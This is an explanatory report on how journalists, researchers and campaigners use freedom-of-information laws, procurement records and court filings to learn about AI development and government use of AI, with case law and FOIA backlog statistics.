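# What independent outsiders can learn about AI development from public records

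## Which public records bear on AI development, and who has to release them?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Developers' staff know how much computing power went into each model, how it did in safety tests and what it got wrong, and the companies mostly decide for themselves how much of that to publish.

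Outsiders can also learn about AI development from public records, which are documents that the public may see by law or by official publication. An agency may post a record or release it on request, and a court may keep it in an open case file. Legislators set up these systems so that citizens could watch governments, courts and public spending. Few of those legislators had private technology companies in mind, so outsiders who study AI this way are relying on systems designed for another purpose.

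An outsider here means anyone without special access, such as a journalist, academic, campaigner or local resident. Third-party auditors are also independent, but they start with much more access because a developer lets them examine its models or practices.

### What an outsider might want to know

Someone following AI development from outside would mostly want answers to five questions.

1. What are developers training, and with what resources? Chips, electricity, data, money and staff all count. The developer holds nearly all of this information, though a data centre usually needs planning permission and a power connection, and local officials keep files on those.
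2. How do developers test their models, and what do the tests show? The companies run most tests themselves. Governments run some: in August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release.
3. What has gone wrong? A developer can know about a security breach or a misbehaving model long before anyone else does. Regulators, police and courts hear about some of these incidents, usually later.
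4. What have governments agreed with developers? The answer includes purchase contracts, testing agreements and looser understandings. One party to each of them is a government, so at least one public body should have a copy.
5. Where do people use AI systems, and for what? A police force knows whether it uses facial recognition, and a benefits office knows whether software scores its claimants. Private companies' use leaves a much thinner trail.

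Public records should reveal the most about agreements with governments and governments' own use of AI, because officials sign the agreements and buy the systems. In *Freedom of Information Laws and Access to Government Data*, the lawyer Karr argues that while US regulation of AI is still young, information requests are "familiar, flawed tools" that can show what data governments collect and how they use it. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing how AI systems are trained and tested.

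### Four places to look

Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws require public bodies to release records they hold on request, unless an exemption (a legal ground for withholding) applies. In the United States, the federal law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Officials write the emails, minutes and briefings released this way to do their own jobs, mostly without outside readers in mind, so the records are candid. They are also incomplete, because a request can only produce what somebody happened to write down.

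A FOIA requester must reasonably describe the records but does not have to give a reason for wanting them. The U.S. Code also requires agencies to post released records online once people have requested them three or more times, so later researchers can read those records without filing their own requests.

Procurement records are published notices or data entries about what a government buys, from whom and for how much. The law requires contracting officials to advertise many purchases and report who won, partly to keep the competition fair and partly so that others can check the spending. An entry may name an AI company and a sum but describe the purchase in only a line or two.

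Research funders publish grant databases. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, accounts for public money by publishing an entry for each award with the recipient, the amount and a short summary. The summary generally describes what the researchers proposed to do, which may differ from what they later did.

In a lawsuit, the parties file complaints, motions and exhibits, the judge writes rulings, and the court lists all of it on a docket, most of which is open to the public unless the judge seals it. Each side writes to win, so an allegation in a complaint proves little by itself. Lawsuits are useful because of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand relevant documents to the other. Unlike an FOI officer, a court can force a private company to give up internal papers, and some of those papers later appear in public filings.

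### Why a company's own files are mostly out of reach

FOI laws apply to public bodies. Anyone may ask Anthropic for its test results, but no FOI law requires it to reply. A company's document can become available through public records only if a government holds it or a court case discloses it.

Governments do hold a good many. Companies that deal with agencies leave business information in the agencies' files, and the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *State & Federal Public Records Laws* (2025), advises people in lawsuits to look there for their opponents' papers. (FOIA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information blocks a good deal of this.)

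The leading case on what counts as "holding" a document is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A private group of researchers had used federal grant money to compare diabetes treatments, and critics of the study requested the raw data from the federal health department under FOIA. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that data generated by a private grantee are not "agency records" if no agency has ever obtained them, even if the government paid for the work and supervised it. The department had a right to obtain the data but had never used it, and the Court held that the right alone was not enough.

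Congress made an exception to this rule in the late 1990s. Requesters can now obtain some grantees' data if an agency relied on the published findings when it issued a regulation with the force of law.

The same reasoning applies when a government institute tests an unreleased AI model through the developer's interface, or when its staff read a safety report on a screen at the developer's office. The notes they write afterwards are agency records. The model almost certainly is not, and the report they read but did not take away probably is not either. An agency that wants to keep a company's material from requesters can therefore avoid taking a copy.

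FOIA can reach records held by private bodies in two narrow cases. It covers information that a contractor keeps for an agency for the purposes of records management. The Court in *Forsham* also left open the possibility that FOIA covers a private body working under the government's "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision", as Morgan Lewis notes. No frontier developer appears to be under anything close to that level of supervision.

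### Who the laws cover

The main access laws differ in which bodies they bind and in who may ask.

| Law | Who must answer | Who may ask | When it reaches a company's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal: Freedom of Information Act | Executive-branch agencies, including independent regulators; not Congress, the courts or the President's closest staff | Any person | An agency has obtained it, or a contractor keeps it for the agency |
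| US states: a separate act in each state | State and local bodies; details vary | Anyone in most states; only the state's own citizens in some | Varies; generally when a state or local body holds it |
| UK: Freedom of Information Act 2000 (Scotland has its own act for Scottish bodies) | Public authorities that the Act lists, such as departments, councils and police forces, plus companies that public bodies wholly own | Anyone, anywhere | An authority holds it, or someone else holds it on the authority's behalf |
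| EU: Regulation 1049/2001 | The Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and most EU agencies under their own rules; not national governments, which have separate laws | EU citizens, and people or organisations based in the EU | An EU institution holds it, including papers it received from a company |

Some states accept records requests only from their own citizens, a restriction the US Supreme Court upheld in 2013. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered, accepts requests from anyone. In the EU, the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission, so the EU regulation on public access to documents covers what developers send it, though exceptions for commercial interests may still prevent release.

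A legislature can also exempt a single body from freedom of information law. The UK did this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, including a programme on AI safeguards. The government's stated reason, quoted in a decision by the UK information regulator (the ICO), was that ARIA would be small and that answering requests would burden it. The civic-technology charity mySociety objected in *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) that Parliament has excluded very few public organisations outright, and gave the Queen and MI5 as other examples.

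The burden argument looks weak because DARPA, the US defence research agency on which ARIA was modelled, has to answer FOIA requests, as campaigners pointed out in mySociety's *new research agency exempt from scrutiny* (2021). ARIA still answers requests under separate rules on environmental information and publishes its replies, according to *ARIA* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Requesters can also try ARIA's parent department, which the Act covers.

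### When a public body says the law does not apply to it

A statute sets out ARIA's exclusion, but in the United States the government has sometimes argued, after receiving a request, that the body in question was never an "agency".

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to review advances in AI and to advise Congress and the President. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its fifteen members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and senior AI figures from Microsoft and Google. The commission met in private. By September 2019 it had held at least 13 meetings and heard more than 100 briefings without publishing agendas or minutes, according to a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group.

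EPIC had asked the Defense Department for the commission's papers that February, and asked the commission itself in September. The commission acknowledged the request but sent nothing. EPIC sued sixteen days after its September request, and the government replied that FOIA did not cover the commission.

Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument on 3 December 2019. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), rests mainly on the wording of two statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had set up the commission "in the executive branch" and called it an "independent establishment". The same statute created a cybersecurity commission and expressly exempted it from FOIA, which showed that Congress knew how to write an exemption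 and had not written one for the AI commission.

As a fallback, the government argued that the AI commission only gave advice. For units close to the President, courts look past the statute's wording and ask whether the unit has substantial authority of its own or only gives advice. McFadden answered that this test was for units in the White House, which the commission was not, and that a body which investigates, evaluates and recommends would pass it anyway. He also found it odd that the government said the commission had no independent authority while insisting that the President had no control over it.

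The commission released its first 105 pages of records in January 2020 and continued releasing records roughly monthly for more than a year. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that it also had to open its meetings to the public under a separate law on advisory committees. The parties settled in July 2021, and Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the court then dismissed the case. By then the commission had disclosed thousands of pages, and the settlement dealt only with EPIC's legal fees (EPIC 2021). The commission closed that October.

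EPIC won about as fully as a requester can. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* page lists emails of Schmidt and four other commission members from technology companies, working-group papers, and a staff exchange, with the names blacked out, about a footnote attacking European privacy law. The records also showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. The releases that EPIC describes from 2020 and early 2021 concern the commission's own business, and none of the descriptions points to papers on how Google, Microsoft or Amazon trained or tested a model.

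McFadden remarked that his case would have been much different if the commission had been in the White House. The U.S. DOGE Service, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff, is in the White House, and whether FOIA covers it is disputed. FOIA's coverage of White House offices matters for AI because their staff shape much of US policy on it. The Office of Science and Technology Policy answers FOIA requests, but a 1996 appeals ruling exempts the National Security Council.

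Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked DOGE in early 2025 for records such as organisational charts and financial disclosures. The government refused, arguing that DOGE only advises the President. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper found that FOIA probably covered DOGE because the President's orders gave it power to "implement" an agenda.

The government responded with a declaration from DOGE's acting administrator that DOGE itself had no authority and that the DOGE teams inside agencies answered to those agencies. Cooper allowed limited discovery to check this. This account comes from CREW's *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026), which gives one side's version, but the outline matches the court orders.

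The U.S. Supreme Court then told the appeals court to narrow the discovery, adding that a body's status under FOIA "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade" (*Order List*, 6 June 2025). In other words, influence over agencies is not the same as authority over them. The appeals court cut several of CREW's questions in July 2025 and let the rest stand, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*. The government petitioned again, and on 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, as Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court will hear the Trump administration’s argument that DOGE is exempt*.

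The dispute is therefore unresolved, and the June 2025 order freezes discovery until the Court gives judgment. The government's petition, U.S. DOGE Service (2026), concerns how far a court may order discovery against a presidential advisory body to find out whether FOIA applies to it. The judgment may leave open whether FOIA applies to DOGE, since the petition does not directly raise that question.

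The government says that such discovery can give a requester much of what they asked for before anyone has decided that FOIA applies, and that it intrudes on the confidentiality of presidential advisers. CREW replies that, without discovery, a President could escape FOIA by placing a powerful body in the Executive Office and keeping its real authority vague. If the government wins, someone seeking records from a new White House unit may have to rely on executive orders and press statements to argue about the unit's powers, which only the government can describe in full. CREW partly got around the problem by also sending a request about DOGE to the Office of Management and Budget, and the government agreed to process that one.

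## What have freedom-of-information requests revealed about AI?

Most public bodies accept that freedom-of-information laws cover them. From requests to those bodies, outsiders have learned a good deal about how governments use AI, less about what AI companies want from governments, and almost nothing about how the companies make their models. This is partly because of how requests work.

### Asking for a record that officials can find

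In January 2025 somebody asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, the minister who ran it. Kyle had said publicly that he used the chatbot, and the requester linked to OpenAI's instructions for exporting an account's history.

On 11 February, DSIT refused a request for an export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history. UK departments may refuse a request if answering it would cost more than £600, which the rules equate to 24 hours of work. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains why this request would exceed the limit. A ChatGPT export contains a web page of the chats, a data file and any attachments. Kyle had typed in both private and official questions, and the Act covers only the official ones. Staff would have had to make the data file readable and then separate the two.

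The refusal included a suggestion that the requester ask instead for "a plain text copy" of what Kyle had typed and received as Secretary of State, which staff could take from the web page within the limit. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) dates the new request to the same day and the release to 11 March, eight weeks after the first request. Both requests covered much the same information, but the second required staff to open a different file.

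A requester in Scotland learned little from five broad questions in November 2025 about AI strategy, suppliers, systems, risk and data protection. The Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026) gives the replies. Officials refused to answer three of them because of the cost. A search on the strategy alone had returned thousands of documents, and listing suppliers would have meant searching every record the government holds, because staff file papers by subject, not company name. The government had no general AI risk assessment to send. Asked which systems were in use, officials pointed to a public register.

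A good request matches how officials keep their files, naming an office, a subject, a period and, if possible, a particular meeting or document. In *Meetings with Mistral AI*, Pouré asked the European Commission for emails, agendas and minutes from specific meetings with Mistral, a French AI developer, and named the dates and the officials who attended. He could give these details because the Commission publishes lists of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. The website hosting the request does not show whether the latest reply contained any documents.

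### What happens after the request arrives

The United States has no £600 cap, but agencies may charge fees. Commercial requesters pay for search, review and copying, while journalists and academics pay only for copies beyond the first 100 pages. Anyone can ask for a fee waiver, but they must show that release would contribute significantly to public understanding of the government's operations or activities, and that they are not acting mainly for commercial benefit. Someone seeking a waiver for records about OpenAI therefore has to explain what the records would show about an agency.

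A sensible request letter addresses fees at the outset. The NYCLU (2024), the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), requested records under the state's law, asked to be told about any fees above $100, and offered to accept the records that were easier to provide first.

Requesters can apply for expedited processing. Under FOIA, agencies grant it when a delay could threaten someone's life or safety, or when a person whose main work is informing the public urgently needs to report on federal government activity. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite. Approval moves the request towards the front of the queue but doesn't set a release date.

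Staff then search for the records. Courts expect the search to be reasonable, not perfect, so a requester who names the likely email accounts and search terms leaves less to the agency's judgment. Next, staff black out the exempt passages, mark the exemption beside each, and release whatever they can reasonably separate from them. The law gives agencies 20 working days to decide, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. Agencies seldom meet these deadlines, according to the Media Law Resource Center (2023), and requesters often wait months just to learn whether an agency has the records.

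A requester unhappy with the answer has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency. If the appeal fails, or the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue in federal court, where the government must justify what it withheld, usually with a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. The process is cheaper in most of the UK, where the requester asks the department to review its decision, then complains to the ICO for free, and can appeal from there to a tribunal.

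### When the record is a database

Government AI systems run on databases, which fit awkwardly into laws written for paper files. FOIA requires agencies to release existing records but not to create new ones, and agencies have argued that pulling figures out of a database creates a new record. If courts had always agreed, outsiders would have had trouble checking the data behind any automated decision. Karr argues that court decisions have kept FOI laws useful for overseeing such data, and two federal appeals rulings support his argument.

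The first case began when the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, asked the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, how many weapons used in crimes had once belonged to police. The trial court sided with the bureau on the grounds that searching its database would have produced a new record, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in December 2020 and reissued its opinion in September 2021, with one of the three judges dissenting (*Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ*, 2021). The majority reasoned that an agency with a database already possesses the many arrangements of data inside it. Treating every search result as a new record could make FOIA "a nullity in the digital age", according to a passage quoted by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), which had filed a brief in the case.

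The second ruling concerned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The ACLU requested data on arrests, detentions, deportations and the risk assessments that ICE uses in deciding whom to detain. ICE keeps each kind of event in a separate database, and only an identification number called an A-Number links a person's arrest to their later detention or removal. ICE withheld the A-Numbers as private, so the ACLU had five datasets that it could not link. It proposed that ICE replace each number with a meaningless code, using the same code for a person across all the datasets. ICE answered that this would create new records.

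In January 2023 the appeals court in New York sided with the ACLU. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *ACLU Immigrants’ Rts. Project v. ICE*, the court reasoned that ICE had made an exempt number the only key to records that were not exempt, and used that key itself every day. ICE could not cite the exemption to deny the public the same access. Replacing the number with a random code would add no information, so it would not create a new record. The court did not approve such substitutions in every case, and it left open whether ICE could technically apply the codes consistently across all five databases.

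To test whether a risk score predicts anything, or treats some groups worse than others, a researcher has to follow the same people from their scores to what happened afterwards. That is impossible without a common code linking each person's records, however much data the agency releases.

Enforcing such rights can take more than a decade. In another lawsuit over ICE's databases, which began in 2014, the agency at one point proposed a review that would have lasted more than 66 years, according to Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group. In 2021 the court ordered ICE to produce its data dictionaries and lookup tables, which explain what each field and code means. ICE blacked out more than the court had allowed. *DC Judge Orders ICE To Disclose Metadata In FOIA Fight* (Setty, 2025) reported that the court ruled against the agency again in December 2025, eleven years after the lawsuit began.

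### What requests show about governments' use of AI

Kyle's chats were fairly ordinary. After *New Scientist* magazine published the records, *The Independent* reported that he had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would give a minister the widest suitable audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought a technology minister would be failing in his duty if he were not trying these tools. He also noted that the logs don't show whether Kyle typed a few idle questions and then consulted experts, or accepted the answers without question.

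The release established that a minister's conversations with a chatbot can be official records, but at least three follow-up requests sent to the department within about a week appear to have produced nothing new. DSIT (2025) answered a request for all its ministers' chats by classing the information as accessible by other means, presumably because it had already published Kyle's. In *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025), DSIT withheld staff emails about *New Scientist*'s questions.

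In the third follow-up, someone requested the prompts and answers of four other ministers, in their official capacity only. The same restriction had worked in the request about Kyle, but this one also covered other AI tools. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the material but called the request vexatious. In UK law, that term can cover an honest request if answering it would impose a "grossly oppressive burden". The department argued that exempt passages were scattered throughout a large volume of material.

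Some of the reply does not fit the question. It mentions search results unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, which the requester had not asked for, and suggests narrowing the request to an email with a particular subject line. Staff appear to have reused text from the answer to a different request. A complaint to the ICO could have tested how carefully the department had measured the burden.

The ICO has since set out the general rule that if staff use an AI tool for work, the Act covers both their prompts and the tool's output. The rule appears in ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, part of the guidance that ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* announced on 6 May 2026. If the tool stores past conversations, the public body must search them when a request calls for it. Officials may not withhold an AI's answer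 merely because it is wrong. Most of the guidance covers requests that members of the public draft with AI. Some of those are long, repetitive and full of invented case law, but officials still have to answer them if they meet the Act's basic conditions.

The rule is clear but has two limits. It depends on the tool keeping the conversation, which is presumably why the ICO tells officials to move official material into their own filing systems. The guidance also still allows refusals on grounds of cost and burden, so DSIT could again refuse to release the four ministers' chats on those grounds.

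Requesters in the United States have asked for much the same things. FOIAengine, a commercial database, collects the lists of incoming requests that federal agencies publish. In Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies*, FOIAengine co-creator Randy Miller counted well over 100 requests about AI in roughly the first eight months of 2025. News organisations sent 36 of them and non-profits sent 25.

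Several requests concerned Elsa, a generative AI tool that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched on 2 June 2025 to help staff, including the scientists who review new medicines. Within ten days, a campaign group and two law firms had asked for the studies behind it, the records of its training, and the manuals that govern its use. Other requesters asked for the Education Department's papers on AI in schools and border officials' assessments of AI-equipped drones. A *New York Times* reporter asked the Treasury for every chat between a named employee linked to the Department of Government Efficiency and any AI system.

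Miller's article covers what people asked for, not what agencies sent back. It does report that one of the two law firms obtained about 1.2 million pages from the FDA in an earlier lawsuit over Pfizer records. Requests about Elsa are unlikely to yield that much, but the lawsuit shows that the agency can release records in bulk when a court presses it.

On 31 July 2026 The War Horse, a non-profit newsroom that covers the military, asked the Defense Department for records of how its senior leaders use generative AI. It received none and sued on 15 September. Democracy Defenders Fund, which filed the suit on the newsroom's behalf, says in *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) that the aim is to learn whether officials have typed classified material into commercial systems. By the time of the suit, the Pentagon had given its staff access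 to Google's Gemini and agreed to run several companies' models on classified networks. The public can learn from press releases that officials have these tools, but only internal records would show how they use them.

The most concrete disclosures about AI in government concern surveillance. The technology news site 404 Media groups its reporting from government records on its *FOIA* page, which includes a Homeland Security document on Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-scanning app. According to the document, people may not refuse a scan, and the agency will keep the photos for 15 years whether or not the person is a US citizen. Another story used search data from Flock, a company whose AI-enabled cameras read licence plates in more than 5,000 US communities, to show that local police were running searches for ICE. In a cache of police emails, 404 Media found at least two agencies buying GeoSpy,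 a tool that uses features such as buildings and soil to work out where a photo was taken.

These records are useful because they establish specific facts that agencies had not publicized, such as how long an agency keeps a photo, who searched a camera network and why, or which police force bought what. Police emails and camera logs often come from state and local bodies under state laws, so a researcher who files only federal requests would miss them.

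### What requests show about company lobbying

Governments also keep records of what AI companies say to them. For more than a year in 2024 and 2025, Neus Vidal and Nasir Muftić of The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns on lobbying, sent FOI requests to seven European governments for records of meetings and correspondence with large technology companies about AI. FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information platform, published their investigation.

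The governments admitted to numerous meetings with companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Getting the contents was harder. Vidal (2025) describes the replies of six public bodies in five of the countries:

| Public body | What it released | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| UK Department for Business and Trade | Redacted documents | Personal data; commercial interests |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Nothing | Cost limit |
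| German Federal Chancellery | Nothing | Extensive effort, possible fees |
| Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment | Redacted documents | Companies' commercial interests and confidentiality |
| Spanish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | No minutes | Minutes are internal notes |
| Danish Ministry of Digital Government and Gender Equality | Confirmation that meetings took place | Nobody took minutes |

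In all, there were three refusals, two partial releases and one body with no minutes. The German reply may not have been an outright refusal, since the Chancellery mentioned fees that the requesters could perhaps have paid. Vidal doesn't say how many requests were sent or refused in total, so we can't calculate a refusal rate from her account, and she writes as a campaigner for openness. Only the British business department and the Irish one cited the protection of companies. The others cited the work involved, the status of minutes, or the lack of any minutes. A different request might avoid the objection about work.

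There is some evidence that narrower requests can succeed. In June 2025 DSIT (2025) partly answered a request by releasing briefings that officials had written for Kyle's meetings with technology companies, including one with Nick Clegg, for years Meta's head of global affairs. The same department had told Vidal and Muftić that answering their request would cost too much. Briefings for a minister's meetings are easier to locate than records of every contact with every large technology company on AI. However, officials write briefings before the meeting, so these documents cannot show what the company then said.

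Vidal found companies' meetings with EU institutions easier to trace than their meetings with national governments. The companies' letters can be harder to obtain. The Irish Times (2026) described in January a year-long fight to make the European Commission release what Meta, Google and other companies had written to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Outsiders can learn from meeting records whom to ask about, but the correspondence might show what the companies wanted.

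Nieman Reports' *Journalists From Across the Globe Join Forces to Investigate Big Tech Lobby* describes how more than 40 journalists spent about nine months investigating technology companies' efforts to head off regulation, from Paraguay to Australia. They filed hundreds of information requests, read visitor records and company reports, and interviewed hundreds of people. In Germany, members of parliament can also get information by putting formal questions to the government. In May 2026 the federal government answered one from Green members about its meetings with technology companies from outside Europe (Bundestag's *Treffen der Bundesregierung mit außereuropäischen Tech-Unternehmen* (2026)). The answer is published, so anyone can read it without filing a request.

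### What requests show about the making of frontier models

None of the releases described so far contains a frontier developer's training plan, a figure for its computing power or the results of its safety tests. Either governments do not have such records to release, or few people have asked for them.

Low demand is part of the reason these requests have revealed little about how AI is developed. Miller's survey of 2025 quotes requests from ten people. Eight asked about agencies' own use of AI or their plans for it. Of the other two, a PCMag reporter wanted records on threats to undersea cables and the AI infrastructure that depends on them, and a WIRED reporter wanted consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission that linked chatbots to suicide or self-harm. The request closest to a model's inner workings was one to NASA for audits of AI models, covering bias, effectiveness and privacy.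 None of the ten asked how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had trained or tested a system. However, Miller picked his examples from more than 100 to illustrate the government's adoption of AI, so they cannot show that nobody asked.

The law supports the other explanation. Under *Forsham*, US agencies need not release documents they never obtained, and exemptions for commercial information may let governments withhold documents they do hold.

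Even if both explanations are right, a few public bodies could still hold useful records. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of DSIT, so the Freedom of Information Act covers it. The US Commerce Department's testing body and the EU's AI Office are also worth trying. Officials at these bodies must write to companies about access, schedules and what they may publish, and probably keep agreements and meeting notes.

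A requester could apply the lesson of Kyle's chats and ask for one agreement, or for the dates when a named model arrived for testing and officials returned their comments. A list of dates should fit within the £600 limit. If it showed that testers had the model for only a few days before launch, that would be important evidence of how much the test was worth, and it wouldn't expose any trade secret. The test results would be much harder to get. Officials can also release only what they know, which may be far less than the developer knows about its own model.

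## How long do requests take, and how often do they succeed?

Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history came out eight weeks after someone first requested it. Few people who request AI records from the US government can expect an answer that quickly.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), 13.7% more than the year before. They also closed a record 1,635,055 requests, but their backlog of requests still open after the legal deadline grew by 27% to 339,671, more than three times its size in 2015.

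Simple requests, which ask for little material, took an average of 48.96 working days (about ten weeks), up from 44 the year before and 23 in 2015.

Meanwhile, the number of full-time staff handling requests fell from about 5,628 to 4,823. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, compares staffing with backlogs at 25 large agencies. Its table suggests that staffing affects backlogs but doesn't fully explain them. The National Science Foundation went from five FOIA staff to eight and cut its backlog from 784 to 220. The Defense Department lost only about 1% of its FOIA staff, yet its backlog grew by 42%.

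### What counts as success

In 2025, agencies released at least some material in response to 93.72% of the 824,767 requests they decided on the merits. Deciding a request on the merits means choosing what to release and what to withhold under the exemptions.

Agencies released records in full in only 18.9% of the merits decisions and in part in another 74.82%. A partial release might be missing one phone number or nearly every paragraph, and the statistics don't distinguish between the two.

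The merits decisions also leave out half of the requests that agencies closed. Agencies closed the other 810,290 for procedural or administrative reasons. The commonest reason by far, at 29.73% of all closed requests, was that staff found no records. Agencies also closed requests because they were improper, duplicated another request or described the records too vaguely, or because the requester withdrew. The success rate therefore depends on which requests go into the denominator:

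| Requests counted | Number | Agency released something | Agency released everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 824,767 | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| Decided on the merits, or no records found | about 1.31 million | 59% | 12% |
| All closed requests | 1,635,055 | 47% | 9.5% |

The middle row is probably the best guide for someone who writes a competent request, because it leaves out duplicates and badly drafted requests but keeps searches that found nothing. Those searches matter for AI because, under *Forsham*, an agency that never obtained a copy of a developer's document has nothing to release.

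Withdrawn requests inflate the count of closed ones too. The Education Department closed 3,916 requests in 2025, about a quarter more than in 2024, but *A tale of two agencies* (Blutstein, 2026) notes that requesters withdrew 1,508 of them. Some may have found what they wanted elsewhere, and others may have given up waiting.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* (2026) lists among the year's improvements that agencies decided 91% of requests for expedited processing within the ten days allowed, though a decision can be a refusal. The average decision time still rose from about 19 days to 25, so the remaining 9% must have waited a very long time.

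Agencies received 32,059 internal appeals from requesters, 59% more than the year before, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652. The law gives agencies 20 working days to decide an appeal, but they took almost 94 on average.

### Why national averages mislead about AI

The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests in 2025. Most of its requesters want immigration files, usually their own or a client's. Staff know where these files are and have handled thousands of them. The department also accounted for about three quarters of the increase in closed requests between 2024 and 2025, so the record number of closures is weak evidence of how other agencies performed.

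A request for emails about a testing agreement with OpenAI is much harder for staff to process. In early 2026, a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee, a panel of officials and requesters that advises the National Archives, surveyed 193 people who process requests. According to the committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), respondents named emails as the hardest records to process and complained about requests for "any and all" records on a subject. A newcomer might well ask about AI that way.

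AI records are also often scattered across agencies. A paper on the security risks of a new model might contain comments from the Commerce, Energy and Defense Departments and the White House. Before releasing it, the agency that received the request may have to consult the others, and each has its own queue. Agencies sent each other 8,117 consultations in 2025 and had 4,124 pending at the end of the year. Some take years. In September 2024, the Commerce Secretary's immediate office still had a consultation pending from February 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *DOC FOIA Annual Report* (2024).

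Averages for closed requests also leave out every request still waiting, so an agency that answers easy requests and ignores hard ones can report a short average time. When it finally closes an old request, its average gets longer.

### The Commerce Department's queue

The Commerce Department is an example of how large these effects can be. Its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), houses the government's testing body for frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (originally the US AI Safety Institute). NIST's request figures cover all its work, from building failures to semiconductor subsidies, so they are only a rough guide to AI requests. The latest detailed figures are for fiscal year 2024.

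NIST closed 201 requests that year and released records for 40 of them, 25 in full and 15 in part. That is 20%, compared with 47% across the whole government in 2025. Among requests decided on their merits, the rate was 70% at NIST and 94% government-wide. NIST found no records for 56 requests and closed another 33 by merging them with other requests.

NIST refused 50 of the 56 requests for a fee waiver and closed 19 records requests for fee-related reasons. It collected only $812 in fees all year, which covered very little of the cost of the work. Other Commerce offices granted waivers more often. The bureau that controls exports of AI chips, for instance, granted 57 and refused nine.

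The waiting times depend heavily on whether the request produced anything:

| NIST requests closed in fiscal year 2024 | Median, all | Median, where NIST released records |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.5 working days | 63.5 working days |
| Complex | 38 working days | 273.5 working days |

The median complex request took about eight weeks, but the median for those that yielded records was about 13 months. Many of the quick closures must have been refusals, failed searches or merged requests. These medians come from a small number of cases (NIST closed only 31 complex requests), but the gap is large enough to matter. At the end of the year, 63 complex requests were still pending, with a median age of 621 working days, or about two and a half years. The oldest pending request of any kind dated from August 2012.

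Expedited processing helped little. In 2024, NIST granted it once and refused it eight times. The agency closed two expedited requests that year, after 109 and 163 working days, and neither produced any records.

NIST's backlog grew from 99 requests in September 2023 to 165 a year later. It reached 232 by March 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Fiscal Year 2025 Quarter 2*, 2025) and 275 by the end of June 2026 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Fiscal Year 2026 Quarter 3*, 2026). NIST closed 35 requests in the quarter ending that month. At that pace, it would need about two years to clear the backlog even if no new requests arrived. Across the Commerce Department, FOIA staff fell by 26% between 2024 and 2025 while the backlog rose by 40%.

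Other Commerce offices involved in AI policy are no quicker. In June 2026 the export-control bureau had 180 backlogged requests, and the telecommunications agency NTIA, which advises the President on technology policy, had 205. The Secretary's immediate office had 601 and closed 35 in the quarter, a rate that implies a wait of more than four years.

*Government Data Shows Federal Agencies Take Years to Respond* (2025), published by the conservative advocacy outlet The Washington Stand, reports that simple requests to one Commerce Department office took 836 days on average. Open the Books, a spending watchdog, calculated that figure from government data. In the department's report for fiscal year 2024, no office averaged more than 89 working days across all the simple requests it closed, so the watchdog may have used a different year or counted only some requests.

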